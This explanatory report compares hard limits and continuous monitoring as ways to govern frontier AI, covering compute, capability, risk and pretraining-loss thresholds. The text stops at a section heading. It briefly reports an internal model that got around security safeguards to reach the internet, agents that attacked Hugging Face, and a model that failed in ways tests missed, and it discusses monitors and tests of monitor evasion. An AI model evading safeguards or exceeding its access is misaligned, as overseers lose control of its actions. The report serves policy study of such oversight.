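# Hard Limits or Continuous Monitoring: How to Keep AI Training and Deployment Safe

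## What is a hard limit, and how does it differ from monitoring?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Developers and governments have two broad ways of keeping the training and use of such models safe. They can set a hard limit, which is a fixed value of some measured quantity that a developer may not pass until it has met a stated condition. Or they can use monitoring with gradual response, in which they watch the systems continuously and tighten or loosen safeguards as evidence comes in, with no value fixed in advance. Most policies contain some of each. The balance between them became a public question in November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, discussed limits that all companies might share.

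### How a frontier model is made and used

In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a deliberately simplified account of how an AI model is developed. A company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge, unsorted dataset, and then applies further techniques to bring out what the model can do.

In pretraining, a program has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across that whole collection. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. This takes months and a great deal of hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. The result is a base model, which can continue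 a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen, but they can't tell from the loss which abilities will appear. Pachocki writes for OpenAI that it was not at all clear beforehand that strong cybersecurity and mathematics skills would appear at the loss where they did.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. For a time, most of the progress also came from this stage. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's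 *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a period when companies made little headway in scaling up pretraining and instead applied large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing base models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5.

That history matters to anyone setting a limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that gains made at later stages could undermine planned laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, because those laws were largely based on the assumption that stronger models would come from bigger pretraining runs. The paper also suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That now looks wrong, since OpenAI's published loss curve improves steeply in 2026, but the warning about later stages does not depend on it.

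Once a model works, the developer's own staff start using it to write code, run experiments and help with research on the next model, often well before any customer can use it. Internal use of weaker models was more or less harmless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, argues that this is not true of current models, because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. The developer then releases the model to the public or to selected customers. It can still restrict or withdraw the model after release, unless it has published the weights.

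A limit can apply at any transition between these stages. Anthropic, for instance, postponed the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. OpenAI's August measures included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment when a new frontier model starts training, enters internal use and goes on general release, and to let authorities block each step.

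Monitoring is more limited during pretraining, when the model only predicts text and there is little to watch except the loss and occasional tests of unfinished versions. From reinforcement learning onward, the model runs programs and uses tools, and people or other AI systems can check its actions and written reasoning as it works.

### The six parts of a hard limit

Suppose a developer accepts the following rule, invented for illustration. If a model in training solves more than 40 of 100 secret hacking tasks, the developer stops training it until the company's monitoring system can catch 95 of 100 staged attempts at sabotage. Written out in full, the rule has six parts:

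1. The quantity measured: how many of the hacking tasks the model solves.
2. The value: 40 out of 100.
3. The way of measuring: an outside laboratory runs the tasks every two weeks, on problems the developer has never seen, and spends a set number of days on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that the model can do.
4. What must stop: all further training of the model, and all internal use except safety testing.
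5. The condition for going on: the monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 staged attempts, in a trial that the outside laboratory designs.
6. Who decides: a panel of three people whom the company can neither appoint nor dismiss.

If the fourth part no longer requires anything to stop, the rule becomes a trigger threshold. At the 41st task the developer must tighten security, restrict access or call a review, but training continues. Company safety frameworks mostly use thresholds in this sense. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines them as notions of risk set in advance that indicate when additional action is warranted. "Additional action" can be anything from a closer look to a halt, so a reader can't tell from the word "threshold" in a company document whether anything will stop.

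Without the number and the test, only a red line remains: no model may be able to break into a power company's network on its own. Many people could agree to that and still disagree in good faith about whether a particular model had crossed the line. Quantifying the unacceptable harm only partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A tester with a half-trained model still needs to know which result, on which test, should count as a sign that harm on that scale has become possible.

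If the developer keeps the fortnightly tests but drops the value, the compulsory stop and the condition, it is only monitoring. The laboratory reports a score, and the staff decide each time how to respond.

A limit that loses its condition for continuing becomes stricter. The developer must stop and has no way to earn permission to continue, so the limit works as a ban until somebody rewrites it.

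Companies keep the last part, who decides, for themselves more often than any other. OpenAI's framework of December 2023, as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, gave every role to people within the company, but it at least spelled out the procedure. A technical team tests and reports, an advisory group reviews the reports, the leadership decides, and the board of directors may reverse the decision.

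Anthropic made a real sacrifice when it chose to postpone a training run, but in the terms used here the delay is a judgment within monitoring, not a hard limit. The company said what it would hold back, and that it wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment (getting the model to behave as its developers intend). It also said it would wait longer if the improvements fell short in January. But it named no quantity, value or test that outsiders could apply. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, objects that nobody outside saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone judges when the work is good enough. The post does accept that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

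### Monitoring as a loop

In monitoring with gradual response, people observe the system, judge what they have seen, adjust the safeguards and observe again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes one such cycle. The company gave some of its staff access to a model trained to work on its own for long stretches. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and gave users a better view of the model's work and more control over it.

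Continuous monitoring has a counterpart to each of the six parts of a limit, but most are left undecided until the evidence arrives. Staff watch many signals instead of one quantity. They have no set value, and they change how they measure whenever a new kind of failure appears. They decide what to stop, and when to restart it, at the time. Only the decision-maker, normally the developer, is settled from the beginning.

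OpenAI concludes from the episode that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, which counts heavily against any limit that rests on such tests alone. But the example has two weaknesses. It is the company's own account, and the failures had to happen before anyone could respond to them. Responding afterwards was tolerable in this case because few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw the model. It is much less reassuring where the first failure might be irreversible.

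Monitoring can also lead to a halt. Business Standard reports that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. A hard limit differs in when people decide and who bears the burden of proof. They set the consequence before they know which model it will affect or how damaging a delay would be, and the developer must then show that it may continue. Under monitoring, work continues until someone makes a good enough case for interrupting it, possibly while a competitor is pulling ahead. The Frontier Model Forum makes a milder version of this point, saying that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc.

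### From outright ban to pure monitoring

The main options can be ordered by how much people decide beforehand, with an outright ban at one end. Its advocates want governments to rule out autonomous, general-purpose systems smarter than people, citing the controls on weapons of mass destruction and human bioengineering as precedents. Such a ban need not affect the AI that people already have. As Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

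In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. This is a fair question because, if every country took part, the concern about authoritarian states would no longer apply and Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons.

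The conditional limit comes next, and it is the complete form of a hard limit. Pachocki gives the clearest recent example in his essay for OpenAI. He proposes that the industry agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and on what developers must achieve before anyone goes beyond it. He suggests a concrete milestone in the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, but he does not specify a value or say who would decide whether developers had reached the milestone.

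Trigger thresholds are closer to monitoring than hard limits are. For example, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. At the far end of the range is pure monitoring, where the only thing decided in advance is that somebody will be watching.

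Few schemes rely only on hard limits or only on monitoring. OpenAI slowed its work in August 2026 partly because early evidence suggested that its model Astra might meet a threshold the company had set for dangerous cyber capability, and partly because its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that no threshold covered. Kaplan's counterproposal for the industry deliberately combines both approaches. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, it includes capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, tracking of how far AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. The waiting period is a fixed rule, while most of the other measures are forms of observation.

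The distinction also blurs over time because companies revise their limits. Holden Karnofsky (2024) defends this practice in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares if-then commitments, which are promises to put certain protections in place if a model turns out to have certain abilities, to a rough first version of a product that a company tests and improves. He thinks waiting for the rigour of an industry like nuclear power could take decades. This is a good argument for revising trigger thresholds that were written when little was known. It is harder to apply to a hard limit, which is useful only if it still binds when it becomes inconvenient. A developer can revise a hard limit if it wrote down the conditions for raising it beforehand, but a limit it can change on the day the model reaches it is effectively a form of monitoring.

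### Why the choice became pressing in late 2026

AI systems had begun to do part of the work of building their successors. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that risk prevention could keep up. His reasons included the use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Business Standard cites a finding by METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Pachocki thought a sudden run of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and doubted that work on alignment and monitoring would move fast enough to match it.

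Faster progress makes both approaches harder. Monitoring depends on people having time to notice a problem and respond, and OpenAI wrote on 30 November that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. A company that limits only itself puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without its knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. This problem has led to interest in common limits. OpenAI had published its pretraining loss curve earlier in November as a possible basis for them, and on 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return but expressed reservations about basing a limit on loss. By then, neither company had offered a generally accepted definition of when a system becomes too capable to deploy.

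## What can a limit be set on?

Every hard limit needs a quantity to measure, and companies, regulators and researchers have mostly proposed three. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A capability threshold is something a model can do, as judged by tests. A risk threshold is a probability that harm of a given size will occur.

Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more training compute generally goes with a lower pretraining loss, a lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. Capability is a better guide but harder to measure, and risk itself is hardest. The table compares compute, capability and risk on the points that matter most for a limit.

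| | Training compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people measure it before the danger arises? | Yes, before training starts | Only once a model exists, at least in unfinished form | They can estimate it at any time, but not measure it |
| Can an outsider check it? | Yes, from data-centre records | Yes, with good access to the model | Only by redoing the estimate |
| How closely does it track harm? | Loosely | Better, but it leaves out who uses the model and how | Directly, if the estimate is right |
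| How fast does it go out of date? | The compute needed for a given performance falls several-fold a year | The dangerous skill changes slowly, but tests wear out within months or years | The limit can last, but the estimate changes with each model, safeguard and attacker |

### Training compute

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

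C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards, which is where the six comes from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

C = 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

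This is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training on another two trillion tokens would put the model above that threshold.

The developer knows both numbers before it starts the run. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already have to plan large runs carefully because they are expensive. Of the three quantities, only compute can be limited in a way that stops a training run before there is a model to test, steal or misuse.

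Outsiders can also check it from the hardware used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two worked examples from the European Commission. The first applies the formula above to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In the second, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second per chip. The company that rents out the chips can do the second calculation without seeing the model, data or code.

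Deciding which computation to count is harder. A recital of the AI Act includes in the total the compute used for generating synthetic data and for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that developers apply large amounts of reinforcement learning to their base models.

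Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's performance by as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. The model in the example could then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its pretraining total stayed at 9 × 10²⁴. A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of compute rules, found that every existing regime uses training compute to trigger its obligations, and that none bases an obligation on the compute used to run a model.

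Developers might also design models to stay under a compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes the objection that a threshold rewards them for this even if the models are no less dangerous. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer using the same methods with less compute gets a less capable model, whereas it could lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability. This is convincing for a developer that simply trains for less time, but it doesn't cover distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability for about 3% of the computation.

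### How a compute threshold erodes

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a level takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a developer could reach it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year from now. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, the developer would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate, on optimistic assumptions, that the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024. At the faster rate, the same performance would cost about $1.2 million a year later, even if the price of computing stayed the same.

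Nobody knows the true rate with much confidence. An often-cited estimate of 2024, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, was 3 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central figure of 6. The authors work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and at Google DeepMind. They first used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with the equation

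capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate for only three model families. The estimated efficiency gain is 4 times a year using one family and 20 times using another, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The central estimate rose to 9 times a year when they looked at the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

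MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper draws a line through the models that each reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line for 2023 to 2025 implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment implies a factor of 60. For the following year, the paper forecasts a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

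MIRI's approach is less stable than it looks, because each line is based on only a few models. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that such lines occasionally give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. The newsletter's author, who contributed to several of the published estimates, guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says this guess might change from day to day.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Basis | Compute for the same performance after one year | After two years |
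|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The 2024 estimate | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central figure | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 20 times | MIRI, expectation for the next year | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

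Which rate to use depends on the purpose of the limit. MIRI's question is the right one if the limit is meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, since the danger grows as soon as less well-funded groups can copy the leaders. The pace among the most capable models matters more if the aim is to restrain the leaders.

A compute limit may also erode more slowly for small groups. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments in which the Transformer, the standard design for language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements also help mainly in large runs, people with little compute will gain less from them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments were tiny by current standards.

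A fixed limit on training compute seems likely to slow AI progress rather than stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate in passing that, with training compute held constant, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale. The most capable models had been improving by 0.55 units a year in total, so by that estimate a worldwide cap would leave slightly more than half of the recent pace in place. The estimate's range is wide (0.1 to 0.5 units), and a cap might also slow the discovery of methods that only show their value in large runs.

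*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that somebody would have to keep lowering a compute limit to hold capability steady. It adds that if efficiency gains continue, such limits would probably become unworkable at some stage, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Regulators also have reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler mention that models above it may turn out to be fairly harmless, and that smaller companies may come within its scope as computing gets cheaper. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass that threshold in the coming months and reported that the European Commission had not committed to updating it (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A single threshold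 can therefore miss a small, efficient, dangerous model while covering too many others to pick out the few that most need attention.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators and companies should use compute only as an initial filter to decide where to look more closely. The Frontier Model Forum takes the same view in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Hooker goes further, calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

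*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as the basis for an actual pause. It argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can't address failures nobody has thought of, while a limit on compute applies whether or not anyone has foreseen the danger. This is a real advantage over the alternatives. The paper accepts that such a limit would also stop harmless runs and would need a procedure for lowering it quickly.

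### Capability: from a threat to a pass mark

A capability threshold starts from a fear about what somebody might do with a model, or what the model might do by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Stated this way, the threshold is still close to a red line. The following illustration shows how to make it more precise, using an invented test and pass mark.

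1. *The threat scenario.* A small group without a trained biologist wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, divide such an attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.
2. *The skill.* Analysts ask what stops such groups at each stage today, and whether a model could supply it. Suppose that the main obstacle is practical experience, such as knowing why a laboratory procedure has failed. The skill to watch for is then the ability to guide an inexperienced person through failures.
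3. *The test.* Nobody can ethically rehearse the attack, so testers use a harmless substitute. They ask inexperienced volunteers to carry out a laboratory procedure on a safe organism. Half of the volunteers have the model, and the other half have only the internet.
4. *The pass mark.* The model reaches the threshold if the volunteers who use it succeed at least half as often as trained technicians.

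Each step involves a guess. The scenario may leave out an easier route, the missing skill may not be what holds attackers back, and a safe procedure may be simpler than a dangerous one. The pass mark has the weakest basis. It isn't obvious why it should be half the technicians' success rate rather than a quarter, just as there was no stated reason for choosing 40 out of 100 in the earlier invented rule about hacking tasks.

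Koessler and colleagues found a related gap in 2024. Companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because a model may have a dangerous capability when the people who would abuse it have no access to it, or when society has improved its defences.

The main drawback compared with compute is that a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but by then they have spent much of the money and somebody could steal the weights. This is one reason Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter. Outside testers also need to run the model themselves, ideally with the developer's best tools, and may need to see details the developer wants to keep secret.

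Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold stays relevant as training becomes more efficient, because a model that can guide a beginner through a biological attack is dangerous however little compute it took to train. But the tests used to measure capabilities need replacing. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. Somebody then has to find a harder test and decide which score on it corresponds to the old pass mark.

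A limit could also apply to general capability instead of a single dangerous skill. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so an industry agreement could in principle set a limit of 3. Such a limit would be simple to state and would not require anyone to foresee the right threat. But Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. They also find that models with similar overall scores have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Two models could therefore have the same overall score even though only one of them is good at breaking into computers.

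### Risk: probability and severity

A limit can be set directly on risk, which is what people want to avoid. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated level of risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could limit how many percentage points a system adds to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a certain amount of economic damage.

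Many industries use two thresholds together. The British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. In the common version of this scheme, operators whose risk lies between the two values must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In this report's terms, the upper value is a hard limit and the lower one is a trigger threshold.

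Choosing the values is a moral and political matter, and regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Anyone setting an AI threshold would also have to specify which harms count and over what period. A 12-month period would suit company planning but would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

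The greater difficulty is estimating the risk at all. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little history of accidents to base an estimate on, and it may fail in new ways. Koessler and colleagues note that the relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers and on weak points in society.

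Their solution is to use risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and look for the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That capability becomes the threshold, and for now developers rely mainly on it when deciding whether to go ahead. Risk estimates are one consideration among several, and could play a larger role if they become more reliable.

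This could supply the missing pass mark in the biological example, as we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a government will accept an increase of at most one in 1,000 in the yearly probability of a successful attack, and analysts expect five groups a year to try with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by about one in 5,000 at most, since 5 × 1/5,000 = 1/1,000. The testers would then have to find the result in the volunteer experiment that corresponds to that much help. If 50 groups try instead of five, the permitted increase falls to one in 50,000, so a wrong estimate of the number of groups makes the pass mark wrong too.

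The indirect method therefore still relies on an unreliable estimate, but one made earlier. This has some value because the people making the estimate don't yet know which model it will hold back, and critics have time to dispute the assumptions. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will produce artificially low estimates whenever permission to proceed depends on them. They suggest using outside assessors, and asking different people about different stages of an attack so that no one person can steer the total.

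The comparison also needs a baseline. If AI adds to an existing danger, such as cybercrime, the authors would usually limit the increase that AI causes. They insist on measuring that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. But they leave open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If it includes competitors' models, each new release adds only a little risk, and every company can stay within its own limit while the total risk climbs. An industry-wide limit would need either a baseline fixed at a particular date or a cap on total risk.

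### Observed behaviour

A developer could instead set a limit on what its systems do. For example, if a model gains unauthorised access to any computer system, the rule might require all training of that model to stop until the developer has found the cause and an outside reviewer has accepted the remedy. This sets the permitted number of violations at zero. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed an event of this kind, though the company decided to pause only after the event.

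In some ways this is the best quantity to limit. It is much closer to harm than a test score, because a break-in is already a harm or nearly one. It doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. Outsiders can sometimes check it without the developer's cooperation, because the victim has its own records.

Nobody can confirm a violation of this kind of limit until it has happened. By contrast, a developer can calculate the compute for a planned training run, and a test can reveal a skill before anyone misuses it. A record without break-ins gives only limited information about whether one will happen next. If 1,000 independent runs pass without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% level of confidence, because (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Over a million runs, that rate would mean about 3,000 violations. The calculation also assumes that future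 runs resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the next model is more capable. After a break-in, investigators must still establish that the model was responsible and that it had no permission, so the developer needs to have written down what the model may do.

A limit could trigger sooner if it counted attempts that safeguards blocked as well as successful ones. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve risk models, and a limit could use the same data. An attempt that fails inside a sealed test environment provides evidence of a dangerous tendency before anyone outside is harmed.

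The Frontier Model Forum describes a different approach, which it calls outcome-based thresholds. The developer names an intolerable outcome, lists the ways somebody could use a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. The developer can then act before the outcome occurs, but still has to rely on capability tests. The word "uniquely" also raises the baseline problem again, because a second model with the same dangerous ability as the first might not count as unique.

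A limit on recorded violations would also reward poor monitoring. A company that watches its models closely will find more violations than one that barely looks, and would have to stop more often. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify what the company must record and give someone outside the company access to the records.

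## Can pretraining loss serve as a common limit?

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a common limit on pretraining loss, a quantity that comes between training compute and capability. His essay for OpenAI usually calls it perplexity. Twelve days later, Kaplan replied for Anthropic, calling the essay a valuable contribution but listing three drawbacks that any complete scheme would need to mitigate.

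### The mathematics of loss

A base model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To measure the model's loss, testers take a text that it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, so the loss is 3.101 / 3 = 1.03. The third token accounts for about three quarters of the total, so a model can lower its loss a lot by making fewer bad guesses.

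Perplexity expresses the same result in another form:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.03 is a perplexity of 2.81, meaning the model was on average as unsure as if choosing among 2.81 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, the figure Pachocki reports, is another name for the loss. Lower values are better, so a developer would cross such a limit by going below it.

The main text of Pachocki's essay doesn't specify whether the loss is in nats (natural logarithms) or bits (base-2 logarithms). Nats are more likely, because machine-learning software uses natural logarithms by default. The table shows the perplexities for both.

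| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity if the unit is nats | Perplexity if the unit is bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 |
| Start of the window where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| End of that window | 0.68 | 1.97 | 1.60 |

If the losses are in nats, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, and would be about 50% at a loss of 0.70.

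OpenAI measured these losses on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. The losses would be surprisingly low for ordinary prose, but code is easier to predict because it follows a strict grammar and repeats the same names. The parties would therefore also have to agree on the test text for a limit of 0.70 to mean anything.

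### OpenAI's proposal for a first limit

Pachocki first argues that other measures become outdated quickly. The benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period were largely saturated by GPT-4, while OpenAI still uses loss as its main measure of pretraining. He also believes that surprising abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later stages bring out what the base model already contains. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics followed once losses fell below 0.8.

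His other reason is that AI may soon do much of the research on pretraining. Researchers have sometimes missed simple ideas for years, and a capable model might find many of them at once. OpenAI's essay attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but it adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Loss would measure the progress the same way whether people or machines had produced it.

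Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between pretraining losses of 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range. Developers should therefore settle how to evaluate such models, and how to attack one another's safety cases, by the time anyone first uses the models. His example of a milestone for passing the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning.

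There may be little time to agree on a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from around 0.9 to 0.76 between late 2025 and late 2026. At that pace, a model would reach 0.70 and enter the window in about half a year. The remaining drop of 0.06 is smaller than the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the proposal company policy on 30 November. Their essay for OpenAI sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and says it should be used with other evaluations. It also says that the condition for passing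 the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

The essay doesn't specify a value for the loss limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also points out that it doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Loss is also hard to apply to the first principle because no point on the loss scale corresponds to human intelligence. Somebody would have to use other tests to compare a model with a loss of 0.70 to people. Loss fits the second principle better, since successive thresholds need only an agreed order from weaker to stronger models.

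### What Anthropic published, and the case for loss

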